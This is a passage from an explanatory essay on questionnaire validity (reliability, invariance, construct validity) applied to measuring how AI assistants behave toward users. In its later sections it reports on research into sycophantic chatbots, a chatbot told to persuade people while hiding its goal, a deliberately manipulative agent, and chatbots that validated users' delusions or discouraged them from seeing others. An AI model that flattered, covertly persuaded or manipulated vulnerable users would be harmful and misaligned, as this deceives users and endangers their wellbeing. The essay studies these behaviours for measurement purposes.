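Here τ*ⱼ* (tau) sets how high people tend to answer the question at a given level of functioning, and λ*ⱼ* (lambda), the *loading*, is how strongly the answer depends on that level. An *exploratory* analysis estimates the number of factors from the data. A *confirmatory* analysis starts with a predicted structure, such as the eight scales of the SF-36, and measures how well it fits the data. Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010), in *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, prefer confirmatory analysis because it tests a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. A questionnaire has *structural validity* if the structure fits. COSMIN treats every scale as a separate PROM, so good results for the pain scale are not evidence that the vitality scale is valid.

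*Internal consistency* is how strongly the answers within a scale correlate. The usual statistic is *Cronbach's alpha*. If *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of them, then, when all the questions vary equally,

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

COSMIN's pass mark for alpha is 0.70. Ten questions with an average correlation of only 0.2 reach 0.71, and 36 such questions reach 0.90, so a developer can pass by adding questions, even if they have little to do with each other. Alpha can also be too high. Swan, Speyer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring what matters in healthcare* that a very high value may mean that several questions repeat each other. For example, asking patients four times in slightly different words whether they are tired would produce a very high alpha but little information.

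Alpha is also hard to interpret unless a factor analysis has shown that the questions share one factor. Even then, it makes sense only for a *reflective* scale, where the construct causes the answers. In a *formative* scale, the answers together make up the construct. Mokkink and colleagues give the example of a stress questionnaire that asks about events such as divorce, losing a job or a death in the family. Divorce does not generally come with a death in the family, but both belong in the questionnaire. They suggest telling the two kinds of scale apart by imagining that the construct changes and considering whether every answer would change with it. If a patient's physical functioning collapses, most of the ten SF-36 answers should get worse. If a patient's life becomes more stressful, it may be because of a single event, and the answers about other events would stay the same.

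PREMs are more often formative, according to Mokkink and colleagues. A nurse may explain a medicine well and still leave the patient waiting for three hours, just as an assistant can mislead someone without abandoning them. Factor analysis and alpha are not relevant to such questionnaires, and content validity matters even more. Removing one of ten similar questions does little damage to a reflective scale, but a formative scale that omits waiting times measures something different.

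### Measurement invariance

Researchers often want to compare men with women, or Germans with Italians. This requires *measurement invariance*, which means that people with the same level of what the questionnaire measures tend to give the same answers, regardless of their group.

*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* (Kwon, Russell and colleagues, 2022) uses an invented lung cancer patient to explain how a questionnaire can fail. Bill is 70 and lives in the country. He reports moderate difficulty with vigorous activity. His doctor's more active patients think of running when they answer that question, but Bill thinks of walking around his neighborhood without getting out of breath. His score makes him look fitter than he is, so the doctor might choose a harsher treatment. Bill also rates his overall health as poor although he has no symptoms, because for him health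 includes being free of worry.

Researchers use the factor model to check whether the same questions form the same scales in both groups (*configural* invariance), whether the loadings λ are equal (*metric* invariance), and whether the starting points τ are equal too (*scalar* invariance). Comparing two groups' averages requires all three. The ten physical functioning answers each score 1, 2 or 3, and researchers convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100, so a step up on one question adds 5 points. If half the people in one country read one question more leniently and answer a step higher, that country's average rises by 2.5 points, although nobody there is healthier.

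Translation makes this more likely. The original SF-36 includes questions about walking "one block" and feeling "full of pep". A block isn't a very useful measure of distance in a Swiss village, and "pep" has no obvious German equivalent. The FDA therefore expects evidence that the language versions work similarly. It recommends further cognitive interviews if the questions were not written in all the trial's languages. Researchers can use statistics to detect when Germans and Italians with similar health answer a question differently, but they usually have to talk to people to find out why.

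### Reliability and measurement error

People give slightly different answers to the same question on different days, even when they understand it well. Researchers measure this chance variation by giving the same people the questionnaire twice while their health is stable. The FDA suggests an interval long enough for patients to forget their first answers but short enough for their health to stay the same, and mentions one to two weeks as a period over which patients might remain stable. A high alpha can't replace this test, because answers given on one day can agree with each other and still differ from those given on another.

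Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores.

Researchers usually estimate test-retest reliability with the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, which is 1 if each person gets the same score both times and close to 0 if the scores are all noise. COSMIN's minimum is again 0.70.

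Reliability depends on who takes part as well as on the questionnaire. Researchers often convert SF-36 scores so that the general US population has an average of 50 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10. Suppose the physical functioning scale has a reliability of 0.84 in a broad sample with that standard deviation. The variance is 10² = 100, of which 84 comes from real differences between people and 16 from error. In a group of people with similar health, the standard deviation might be only 5, which makes the variance 25. If the error variance is still 16, real differences account for only 9 of the 25, so reliability falls to 0.36, even though each person's score is as precise as before.

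To see how precise one person's score is, researchers convert reliability into the *standard error of measurement* (SEM), the standard deviation of the error:

SEM = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 10 × √0.16 = 4.

Ninety-five percent of errors should be within about 8 points of zero (1.96 × 4). If a patient scores 45, her true score could easily be anywhere between 37 and 53.

A change is harder to measure than a single score, because both the first and the second score contain errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add up: 16 + 16 = 32, which gives a standard deviation of √32, or √2 × 4. The *smallest detectable change* (SDC), the smallest change in one person that random error is unlikely to explain, is therefore

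SDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM = 1.96 × 1.414 × 4 ≈ 11 points.

A change of 11 points may still not matter to anyone. The *minimal important change* (MIC) is the smallest change that patients consider important. Researchers commonly estimate it by asking patients some time after treatment whether they feel better, then averaging the gain among those who say "a little". Other methods give different estimates, and the experts in COSMIN's 2010 study could not agree on a standard for choosing among them.

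Under COSMIN's criteria, the SDC should be smaller than the MIC, so that any change large enough to matter is also large enough to detect. Suppose the MIC for physical functioning is 5 points but the SDC is more than 7. A woman scores 40 before a hip operation and 47 afterwards. A real gain of 7 points would matter to her, but someone whose hip had not changed could gain as much by chance, so her surgeon would learn more by asking her how she is getting on.

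Now suppose that 100 patients have the same operation and gain 7 points on average. Some errors push scores up and others push them down, so they largely cancel out. For the average of *n* people,

SDC of the average = SDC of one person / √*n* = 11 / √100 ≈ 1.1 points.

Random error is therefore very unlikely to explain an average gain of 7. The table shows how both figures depend on reliability when the standard deviation is 10.

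| Reliability | SEM | SDC for one person | SDC for the average of 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.5 | 15.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.84 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.97 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

A PROM that just passes COSMIN's reliability test cannot reliably detect a change of less than 15 points in one person. To detect the 5-point change that matters to the woman with the new hip, it would need a reliability of about 0.97, which few questionnaires achieve. Yet even the least reliable one in the table is precise enough for a study of 100 patients. The FDA notes that an unreliable questionnaire is more likely to hide a real effect than to produce a false one.

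An average gain of 7 points could mean that every patient gained 7, or that half gained 14 and the rest gained nothing. The operation may not have caused the gain, since some patients might have recovered without it. Averaging also removes only random errors. If patients rate themselves 3 points too high out of gratitude to their surgeon, the average will be 3 points too high however many patients answer.

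### Construct validity

Researchers can check a new thermometer against one they already trust. They call such a trusted measure a *gold standard*, and a PROM rarely has one. The FDA gives a possible exception, a questionnaire about sleep, which researchers can compare with recordings from a sleep laboratory. But there is no such recording of pain or fatigue.

Mokkink and colleagues' panel of 43 experts accepted only one kind of gold standard for patient-reported outcome measures, which is the original version of a questionnaire that has since been shortened. The SF-36 can therefore serve as the gold standard for the SF-12, which has twelve of its questions. Researchers have also treated the SF-36 as a gold standard for completely different questionnaires, which the panel considered a mistake. Being widely used does not make the SF-36 correct. If its vitality scale left out something important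 about fatigue, a better questionnaire that included it would agree less well with the SF-36 and so would appear worse.

Researchers test the questionnaire against a set of predictions instead of a gold standard. If it measures what they think it does, they should be able to predict how its scores will relate to other measures and differ between groups. *Construct validity* is the extent to which the scores match these predictions. To pass under COSMIN's criteria, the scores must match at least 75% of the predictions.

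The FDA's 2025 guidance describes an example that would suit the SF-36's physical functioning scale. Researchers ask patients how easily they manage activities that use their legs, and also measure their walking capacity, walking speed and leg strength. They might predict a moderate correlation between the answers and each physical test. They should not expect a very high one, because the answers also depend on patients' circumstances, such as whether they have to climb four flights of stairs to get home.

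Researchers can also compare groups they have good reason to expect will differ. Mokkink and colleagues suggest that people who are off work with back pain should report more disability than those still working. Researchers can also predict that two measures will not be closely related. A physical functioning scale should correlate more strongly with walking speed than the SF-36's mental health scale does. If it doesn't, the physical functioning scale might be measuring patients' general mood.

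Predictions should state how large a correlation or difference will be, and not merely that it will be statistically significant. In a sample of 2,000 people, a correlation of 0.05 is significant, although one measure then accounts for only a quarter of one percent of the variation in the other. Error in either measure also lowers the correlation between them:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

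If the true correlation is 0.8 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.70, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of only about 0.61. Someone who predicted 0.8 would wrongly conclude that the questionnaire had failed.

Researchers need to make their predictions beforehand, because almost any result looks reasonable afterwards. If fitter patients reported *more* limitations, someone could explain this by saying that they attempt more. The choice of comparison also matters. When a patient fills in two questionnaires on the same afternoon, a bad mood can affect both and make them agree. An observer's report or a walking test is better evidence, because the patient's mood affects it less.

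### Responsiveness

Most trials use PROMs to find out whether patients have changed, so researchers also need to know whether scores change when the construct does, which is called *responsiveness*. Mokkink and colleagues regard it as the validity of a change in scores. They test it as they test the validity of a single score, except that the predictions are about changes.

In one study, researchers tested two questionnaires about quality of life with poor eyesight in patients with irreversible vision loss. They predicted that changes on these questionnaires would correlate more strongly with changes on another vision questionnaire than with changes in the sharpness of patients' eyesight or in their general health ratings. They then checked whether each correlation matched their prediction.

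Many researchers instead report an *effect size*, the average change in score divided by the standard deviation at the start. COSMIN's panel rejected this as a test of responsiveness. A large effect size may mean that the questionnaire detects change well or that the treatment was very good, and even an excellent questionnaire may show a small one if the drug doesn't work.

If researchers have a trustworthy way of telling who improved, they can use the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who improved gained more points than one who did not. Chance would give 0.5, and COSMIN's pass mark is 0.70. The FDA also expects a PROM to detect both improvement and deterioration across the whole range of patients in a trial. Someone who reports no limitations on the SF-36's physical functioning scale already has the maximum score, so the scale cannot detect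 any improvement after six months of marathon training.

All these tests assume that patients judge themselves by the same standard both times, but they don't always. After a serious illness, for example, a patient may call pain "mild" when she once called the same level "severe". This is a kind of *response shift*.

### Can a questionnaire pass the tests and still measure the wrong thing?

A questionnaire can do well on standard statistical tests and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a clinic writes one called "Trust in your doctor", in which patients rate whether the doctor is friendly, remembers their name, puts them at ease and is pleasant to talk to. The answers share one factor and have an alpha of 0.90. Patients give much the same answers two weeks later, scores correlate with overall satisfaction, and people who stay with their doctor for years give higher ratings than those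 who leave. But the questions measure charm, so a charming doctor who concealed a mistake would get a very good score for trust.

The main criticism of statistical testing is that a questionnaire can measure the wrong construct very reliably. COSMIN's own researchers, Terwee and colleagues, warn that a high alpha doesn't guarantee that a questionnaire measures the intended construct. The name of a scale can hide the problem, because people who read that trust has risen by 6 points seldom look up the questions.

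By COSMIN's standards, the clinic should have started by asking patients what trusting a doctor involves. Some would surely have mentioned honesty, and a reviewer would have noticed that no question was about it. The clinic also chose predictions that would come true whether the questionnaire measured trust or charm. It could have predicted that scores would fall sharply among patients who found out that their doctor had hidden a mistake from them. A questionnaire about charm might well have failed that test.

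The reply is right about what the clinic should have done, but it makes the whole procedure depend on a step that researchers often neglect and that also requires judgment. Terwee and colleagues ask whether "I have energy" belongs in a questionnaire about fatigue or measures something slightly different, such as vitality. The SF-36's vitality scale includes questions about both having energy and being tired, so its developers evidently thought the two belong together. Factor analysis can show that the answers are closely related, but someone still has to decide whether a person who is no longer tired is therefore full of energy. Terwee and colleagues accept that judgment is needed, and say they did not mean to write a "cookbook".

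COSMIN's rules for recommending a PROM can also be lenient about content. Under the rules that Elsener and colleagues applied, a PROM can be recommended if the evidence suggests that its content validity is sufficient, even if that evidence is weak, and there is at least low-quality evidence of good internal consistency. The SF-36 passed, although they found few studies of content validity for any of the five PROMs they reviewed. A PROM fails only if there is high-quality evidence against it, so it is hard for a poorly studied questionnaire to fail. The EQ-5D, which is shorter than the SF-36, failed because there was such evidence.

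The FDA used to treat validity as a set of separate properties, but its 2025 guidance treats it as a single question of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. A drug company has to set out its reasoning, typically in eight parts. These include why patients are the right people to ask, whether they understand the questions, and whether their answers reflect something other than what the questionnaire is meant to measure. The company then has to provide the most evidence for the parts that are most in doubt. The clinic would struggle to make such an argument, because it would have to explain how four questions about friendliness show that a doctor deserves trust.

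Because validity is tied to a particular use, evidence for one use may not support another. The SF-36 may be precise enough to compare two groups of 100 patients but too imprecise to guide one patient's treatment. Similarly, a satisfaction survey that works well in research may stop working once a hospital's income depends on the results.

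## What would a tested questionnaire about an assistant's conduct contain, and what exists so far?

Researchers give users of AI assistants many questionnaires, but few of the questions are about what the assistant did. Most are about how much users trust it, how understood they feel, or how much they struggle to stop using it. The assistant's conduct can affect all of these answers, but they don't measure it.

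### Trust, feeling heard and problematic use

*Usability* scales measure whether a product is easy to use. Mitchell and colleagues, who survey scales that might suit long-term studies of AI, mention a widely used one that Brooke published in 1996. Ease of use is worth measuring in a spreadsheet, but an assistant can be very easy to use and still give wrong answers, such as telling a tenant the wrong notice period in one clear sentence.

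*Trust* scales come closer to measuring conduct. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) used a scale of three statements, originally about automation in general: "I am confident in the chatbot", "The chatbot is reliable" and "I can trust the chatbot". *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) separated moral trust from trust in performance, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) separated the belief that a chatbot is competent from the emotional confidence users feel in it. These scales show whether people trust an assistant but not whether they should, since people can also trust an assistant that deceives them. Trust scores are more useful alongside an audit, because high trust in an assistant that makes many mistakes is a warning sign.

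*Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) uses a scale of *feeling heard*, defined as the perception that others recognize and respect one's perspective, emotions and agency. In the study, 431 people read about someone receiving an abusive message online, such as "You're an idiot", and then read supportive replies from GPT-4o, laypeople and mental health professionals. They rated how heard each reply made them feel and how well they could cope. The researchers expected people to feel heard when a reply took their perspective, validated their emotions and suggested something they could do. GPT-4o's replies scored highest on all three.

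A reply can do all of that and still be false. The participants were also only imagining the abuse, so the study is weak evidence about how the scale works with people who have a real problem and act on the answer. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* used six similar items, about whether the chatbot made people feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. The chatbots in that study were sycophantic, and a sycophantic chatbot ought to score well on every item. Low scores may be more informative. If someone asks for help with grief and comes away feeling neither seen nor accepted, an auditor has a reason to read the transcript.

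Scales of *problematic use* are about the user's own behavior. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 statements, covering problems such as preoccupation with ChatGPT, losing sleep over it, hiding its use from others, and using it to relieve anxiety. Its developers found that people with higher scores also reported more depression and distress, which suggests that the scale measures more than frequent use. Critics object that heavy use is not a disorder unless there is clear evidence of lost control and harm.

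Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, gave an adapted version to 114 adults who had taken part in an AI study a year earlier. They dropped two statements, about feeling anxious without access and failing to cut down, because these overlapped with another questionnaire in the survey. They also added a statement and changed the answer options. The new version had an alpha of 0.87, well above COSMIN's pass mark. But alpha does not measure how removing two core signs of addiction changed the content, and Suh and colleagues warn that their scores cannot be compared with scores from the original.

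Even the full scale doesn't measure how the assistant behaves. Someone whose app begs her to stay may get the same high score as someone whose app keeps suggesting she call a friend.

### Sycophancy and deception

The closest thing to a tested scale of an assistant's conduct measures sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) started with 30 statements drawn from earlier research and dictionary definitions and revised with feedback from undergraduate research assistants. Over two studies they cut these to eight. Three are about uncritical agreement, such as whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions, three are about obsequiousness, such as whether it "showed excessive flattery", and two are about how excited it seemed.

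A confirmatory factor analysis in a third study gave acceptable results on most measures of fit. The scale also distinguished chatbots told to flatter the user from chatbots told to challenge the user. With possible scores from 1 to 5, the flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70 in the second study, and 3.94 and 2.92 in the third. This test is useful but fairly easy, since commercial assistants probably differ from each other much less than these chatbots did.

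The scale has two larger gaps. First, the people who filled it in were reading somebody else's conversation, so it is closer to a transcript audit by laypeople than to a user report. These readers trusted a chatbot less when it seemed obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), but the person receiving the compliments may not notice. Second, Rehani and colleagues designed the scale to work without a right answer, because a family quarrel seldom has one. As a result, an assistant gets the same score for agreeing with a user whether the user is right or wrong.

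The preprints of 2025 and 2026, where much of this research first appears, seem to contain no validated scale of feeling deceived or manipulated by an AI assistant, although a psychology or medical journal may have published one. The closest match for feeling belittled in the studies described here is a single item in *Watching AI Think* (2026), "The chatbot treated me with respect", which users might well agree with even if the assistant was condescending in a polite way.

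Researchers who need to measure deception write their own questions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat briefly about a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and hide that goal. A control group saw no notice, a second group saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, and a third also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal. Afterwards everyone rated the statement "I feel deceived by my conversation partner" from 1 to 7.

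| What participants saw | Average for "I feel deceived" (1 to 7) | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 1.78 | 12.6 |
| Notice that it was an AI | 1.74 | 13.1 |
| The same notice and the chatbot's instructions | 2.02 | 6.3 |

The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the people who knew its aim felt most deceived, even though they changed their minds least. The item therefore fails as a measure of the chatbot's conduct. It may still be a good measure of feeling deceived, because people can't resent a hidden aim until they know about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr included the item only as an exploratory measure.

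Participants also rated whether the chatbot "was trying to influence my opinion on the policy". The average rating across all three groups was 4.87, compared with 1.85 for feeling deceived. Many people had evidently noticed the chatbot trying to influence them but didn't mind it much, as with the farewell messages of companion apps.

### Asking what the assistant did

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to asking users directly about conduct. The team surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. To decide what to ask, the team analyzed 230 Reddit posts about using AI in distress. Participants reported how often a chatbot had done each of 15 things, such as suggesting coping strategies, giving generic replies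 or promising confidentiality, and whether each of 12 outcomes had followed, such as feeling calmer or contacting a friend.

Participants also rated separately how often their exchanges had been helpful, insufficient but harmless, and harmful. Separate ratings are better than a single scale from "bad" to "good", on which someone whom a chatbot had comforted one day and frightened another might choose the middle. About 75% said their exchanges were helpful often or very often, and 3% said they were harmful that often.

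Yet 54% said that a chatbot had done at least one of three dangerous things: encouraged or normalized harmful behavior, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 19 said so. Part of the gap between 3% and 54% arises because the 3% counts only frequent harm, while the 54% counts anything that had happened even once. But it would have been hard to tell from the overall verdicts alone how many people had experienced such behavior.

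Participants also said whether a chatbot *should* behave in each of the ways they had experienced. This separates what happened from whether they thought it was wrong, while a complaint usually combines the two. Almost three quarters had used a chatbot that agreed with everything or told them only what they wanted to hear, and they disapproved of no other behavior more strongly.

The survey is not yet a tested questionnaire. Participants had to remember twelve months of conversations, often with several products, and nobody compared their answers with transcripts. The team's description of the survey's design mentions no cognitive interviews or retests. Several items cover two things at once. One item asks whether a chatbot "reinforced a belief of mine that was ungrounded, paranoid, or unrealistic", which only people who no longer hold the belief can report.

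### Choosing what to measure

The same survey suggests what users would want a questionnaire to cover. Participants rated the importance of seven qualities in a chatbot that gives emotional support. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations had the highest average, at 4.46 out of 5. Respectful pushback averaged 4.21, and warmth had the lowest average, at 3.99. Questionnaires about feeling heard include almost nothing about this kind of honesty.

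Other constructs come from research on slow harms. In August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues proposed studying assistants as interventions, like drugs, by measuring their effects on people over months. They sort the risks into four groups: social and emotional effects such as loneliness, cognitive effects such as loss of skill, changes in what people believe and want, and clinical effects such as worse mental health. Psychologists already have validated scales for many of these. A *self-efficacy* scale, for example, measures how capable people think they are, so it could detect that a user is losing confidence even while she feels helped. Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to collect such scores together with the conversations, so that they can link a change in the person to something the assistant did.

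The taxonomy that Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026 lists 14 signs of overreliance. It divides the harms that may follow into those to the user's state of mind, to a particular relationship, and to wider social life. A questionnaire could have a question for each, such as whether the user has been seeing friends less. The signs appeared in fewer than 10% of users' messages, so questions about a single reply would miss most of them.

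Both papers are mainly about what happens to users, so they supply material for a PROM rather than a PREM. Researchers would need both measures to find out whether a particular kind of conduct does harm.

### Some illustrative items

The items below are illustrations. Nobody has tested them, and they refer to one conversation that the user can reread while answering.

| Feeling | Items about events | Item about the feeling |
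|---|---|---|
| Misled | "It told me something I later found to be false." "It told me when it was unsure." | "I felt misled." |
| Abandoned | "It stopped helping before I had what I needed." "When it refused to help, it suggested where else I could go." | "I felt that it had left me to cope alone." |
| Diminished | "It made a remark about my intelligence." "It made a choice for me that I wanted to make myself." | "I felt less capable afterwards." |

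An auditor can check most of the event items against the transcript, but not "I felt less capable afterwards". That item may still reveal something the event items missed. The man with the bad knee might truthfully answer that the assistant told him nothing false and still say he felt misled. An auditor who saw both answers would have reason to look for something the assistant implied or left out.

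The items describe different events, so they make up a formative scale, and the developers should not expect a high Cronbach's alpha. They should also report the answers separately, because in an average five polite conversations would offset a dangerous one.

Cognitive interviews would probably show that even the event items are less clear than they look. One respondent might tick "no" for "It told me something I later found to be false", then explain to the interviewer that he has never checked anything the assistant told him. Another might tick "yes" because the assistant recommended a restaurant that closed a week later. The developers would have to add the answer "I haven't checked" and specify that the statement must have been false when the assistant made it.

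Someone else might say that the assistant told him when it was unsure, because he has seen the notice under the chat box that AI can make mistakes. The questionnaire's developers did not have that notice in mind, since it is the same whether the answer is solid or a guess. A woman whose free plan ran out of messages might say that the assistant stopped helping before she had what she needed. This is true, and the company may want to know it, but the assistant did not decide to cut her off. A man might agree that he felt less capable afterwards because the assistant writes better French than he does, even though this doesn't bother him.

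Experts can find some of these problems. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), three specialists reviewed 51 draft statements for a scale. One asked whether "I feel that the AI genuinely cares about me" was about how sincere the AI seemed or how caring. But probably only a user would point out the message limit.

Feeling items can also refer to a specific moment. In the farewell experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the researchers quoted the chatbot's reply to each participant's goodbye and asked how the participant had felt immediately after it. An auditor can then find the message that the answer refers to. This method works only when the researchers already know which message matters, and quoting a message may make people think harder about it than they did at the time.

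### What could scores be checked against?

Researchers who study assistants, unlike those who study pain, can decide in advance what the assistant will do and then see whether users report it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, every participant talked to an agent that the researchers had made manipulative. Participants rated beforehand whether AI assistants in general are honest about what they are trying to do, and afterwards evaluated the one they had used. The earlier ratings help researchers separate a participant's view of this agent from a general trust or distrust of AI.

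*Planted errors* would test the item about false statements. Suppose researchers give 100 people an answer that contains a harmless mistake and another 100 people the correct answer, and both groups then do a task in which the mistake could come to light. If 30 people in the first group and 5 in the second say that the assistant told them something false, users report 30% of misleading conversations (*s* = 0.30) and 5% of the others (*f* = 0.05). These are the two rates that the company choosing between assistants A and B did not know. With them, it can estimate the share *m* of conversations that are misleading from the share in which users say so:

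*m* = (share reported − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If users of the real product report a false statement in 7.5% of conversations, the estimated share of conversations that contain one is (0.075 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 10%. This holds only if people notice real errors about as often as planted ones. They may notice real errors less often, since a real error may never come to light, or more often, since they have more to lose. Some wrongs, such as abandoning suicidal people, are also too dangerous for an ethics committee to let researchers plant.

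*Transcript audits* can cover real conversations, including dangerous ones, but auditors disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists had detailed criteria and a 90-minute training session, and did not know which model wrote which reply. They rated eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of any harm, from 1 to 5.

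Agreement among the three psychiatrists was poor. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 count as poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised it only to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, which are among the cases where a mistake would matter most, and least about replies to people with ADHD.

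The psychiatrists agreed least on whether replies were clear about the limits of AI. One gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a reply could earn a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

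Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements come from different clinical philosophies, and that better measurement will not remove them. That seems right for disagreements about what a reply *ought* to contain, but these two psychiatrists would surely have agreed on whether a given reply contained the reminder. Event items, such as "Did the reply tell the user that it came from an AI?", should therefore produce more agreement than questions about overall quality, such as "Rate its boundaries from 1 to 5". Auditors are likely to be a better standard for event items for the same reason.

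The low correlations may also exaggerate the problem a little, as they do for patients with similar health, because replies from four leading models may not have differed much. Three psychiatrists are a small sample of the profession. Still, if a questionnaire's results differed from one expert's audit, they would not necessarily be wrong, because another expert might have agreed with the users.

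*Later outcomes* don't depend on experts agreeing. Three months after the tenant's conversation, researchers could ask whether her landlord accepted the notice. But outcomes are affected by much besides the assistant's conduct. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89% of participants had encountered a chatbot that suggested professional or crisis support, and nearly all of those thought it should. Yet people who encountered this more often were not detectably more likely to have contacted a professional. If researchers kept only the items that predicted such contact, they might drop a question about something almost everyone considers good conduct.

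None of the three standards is sufficient alone, but they fail for different reasons. An item whose answers reveal planted errors, match what auditors find in transcripts and predict who later loses money would be hard to dismiss.

### Assistants with different manners

Developers would want to use the questionnaire to compare assistants, which differ in manner as well as conduct. If a chatty, encouraging assistant and one that answers in three dry sentences mislead people equally often, users should report it equally often. This is the same requirement of measurement invariance that applies when a questionnaire is used to compare countries.

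Existing measures may mistake a lively or kind manner for sycophancy. The Social Sycophancy Scale averages eight items, two of which are about enthusiasm. If two assistants give identical advice, but readers rate the dry one 3 and the lively one 5 on both of those items, the lively one's overall score is half a point higher. That is about half the difference between the flattering and the challenging chatbots in the third study. Readers' ratings of sycophancy also rose with their ratings of empathy, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24, so an assistant that is merely kind may look like a flatterer.

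A reassuring manner can also hide bad conduct. Suppose the chatty assistant misleads users in 10% of conversations, as the dry one does, but is so reassuring that users report only 15% of these conversations instead of 30%. They still report 5% of the rest, so they report 6% of all conversations. A company that used the dry assistant's reporting rates would estimate that the chatty one misleads users in (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 4% of conversations, less than half the dry assistant's 10%.

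Researchers could test this by planting the same error in a warm answer and a dry one and giving each to a random half of the participants. Responses to "It told me something I later found to be false" should not depend on the tone. Responses to "I felt misled" may well depend on it, which is not necessarily a fault, because people can mind the same mistake more from one assistant than from another.

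The reliability of auditors' ratings can also depend on the model. On the limits of AI, the psychiatrists disagreed most over GPT-5's replies, and on empathy they disagreed most over Grok-4's. Jafari and colleagues warn that reliability measured with one model may not hold for another. Companies change their models every few months, often changing the tone too, so they would have to repeat at least the planted-error test each time.

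## Whose reports are collected, and how does the asking change them?

People who use an AI assistant mostly decide for themselves whether to report anything, whereas a clinic running a trial can give its questionnaire to every patient and remind those who forget it. As a result, even a well-tested question about an assistant can give a misleading result if the people who answer it differ from those who don't. The answers also depend on when the question is asked and who asks it.

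### Who answers

Suppose an assistant has 100,000 conversations in January, and 10% of them disappoint the user. Users rate 5% of the disappointing conversations, always with a thumbs-down, and 1% of the others, always with a thumbs-up. The company receives 500 thumbs-down (5% of 10,000) and 900 thumbs-up (1% of 90,000), so about 36% of its ratings are negative, even though only 10% of the conversations disappointed the user.

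By Bayes' rule, this time written with odds,

odds of a negative rating = odds of disappointment × (rating rate of disappointed users / rating rate of the others).

Suppose 10% of conversations disappoint the user, and disappointed users are five times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating. The company would then get 5 negative ratings for every 9 positive ones, and it would see only that ratio. If satisfied users were instead five times as likely to rate, the same ratio would mean that 74% of conversations had disappointed the user.

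A change in who submits ratings can also look like a change in the assistant. In February, the company starts showing a reminder to rate whenever a user writes "thanks", so satisfied users rate three times as often. In March, it drops the reminder. The assistant also gets worse that month, but many disappointed users have stopped rating because they think nobody reads the ratings.

| | Conversations that disappoint | Disappointed users who rate | Other users who rate | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up | Negative share |
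|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 5% | 1% | 500 | 900 | 36% |
| February | 10% | 5% | 3% | 500 | 2,700 | 16% |
| March | 15% | 3% | 1% | 450 | 850 | 35% |

The share of negative ratings more than halves in February, even though the assistant has not changed. In March, 50% more conversations disappoint users than in January, yet the ratings look slightly better.

Even a very large sample can leave out users who had bad experiences. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, Anthropic conducted 80,508 interviews in a single week. But anyone who had closed their Claude account after a bad experience would not have been invited.

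Choosing conversations at random and following up with users who don't answer helps more. Suppose the company asks users about 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, and 48 of the 600 who answer were disappointed. If none of the 400 who don't answer were disappointed, the true share in the sample is 4.8%, and if all of them were, it is 44.8%. For January's thumbs ratings, the same calculation gives a range of 0.5% to 99.1%. Both extremes are implausible, but any figure between them depends almost entirely on a guess about people who did not click.

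### What can 185 complaints establish?

Almost nobody who had a good experience fills out a form for reporting harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed accounts submitted through the website of the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers screened 237 responses and dropped those that were empty, duplicated or too brief, which left 95 accounts from users themselves and 90 from other people, mainly relatives and partners. Pairs of clinicians then coded what each account described.

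Descriptions consistent with delusions appeared in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%). Of these 102, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, 35 involved persecution, and 47 included a belief that the AI was conscious. The chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs in 50 of them. Of all 185 accounts, 105 mentioned isolation, 61 the breakdown of a relationship, 39 admission to a hospital, and 31 the loss of a job. Four relatives or acquaintances reported a suicide.

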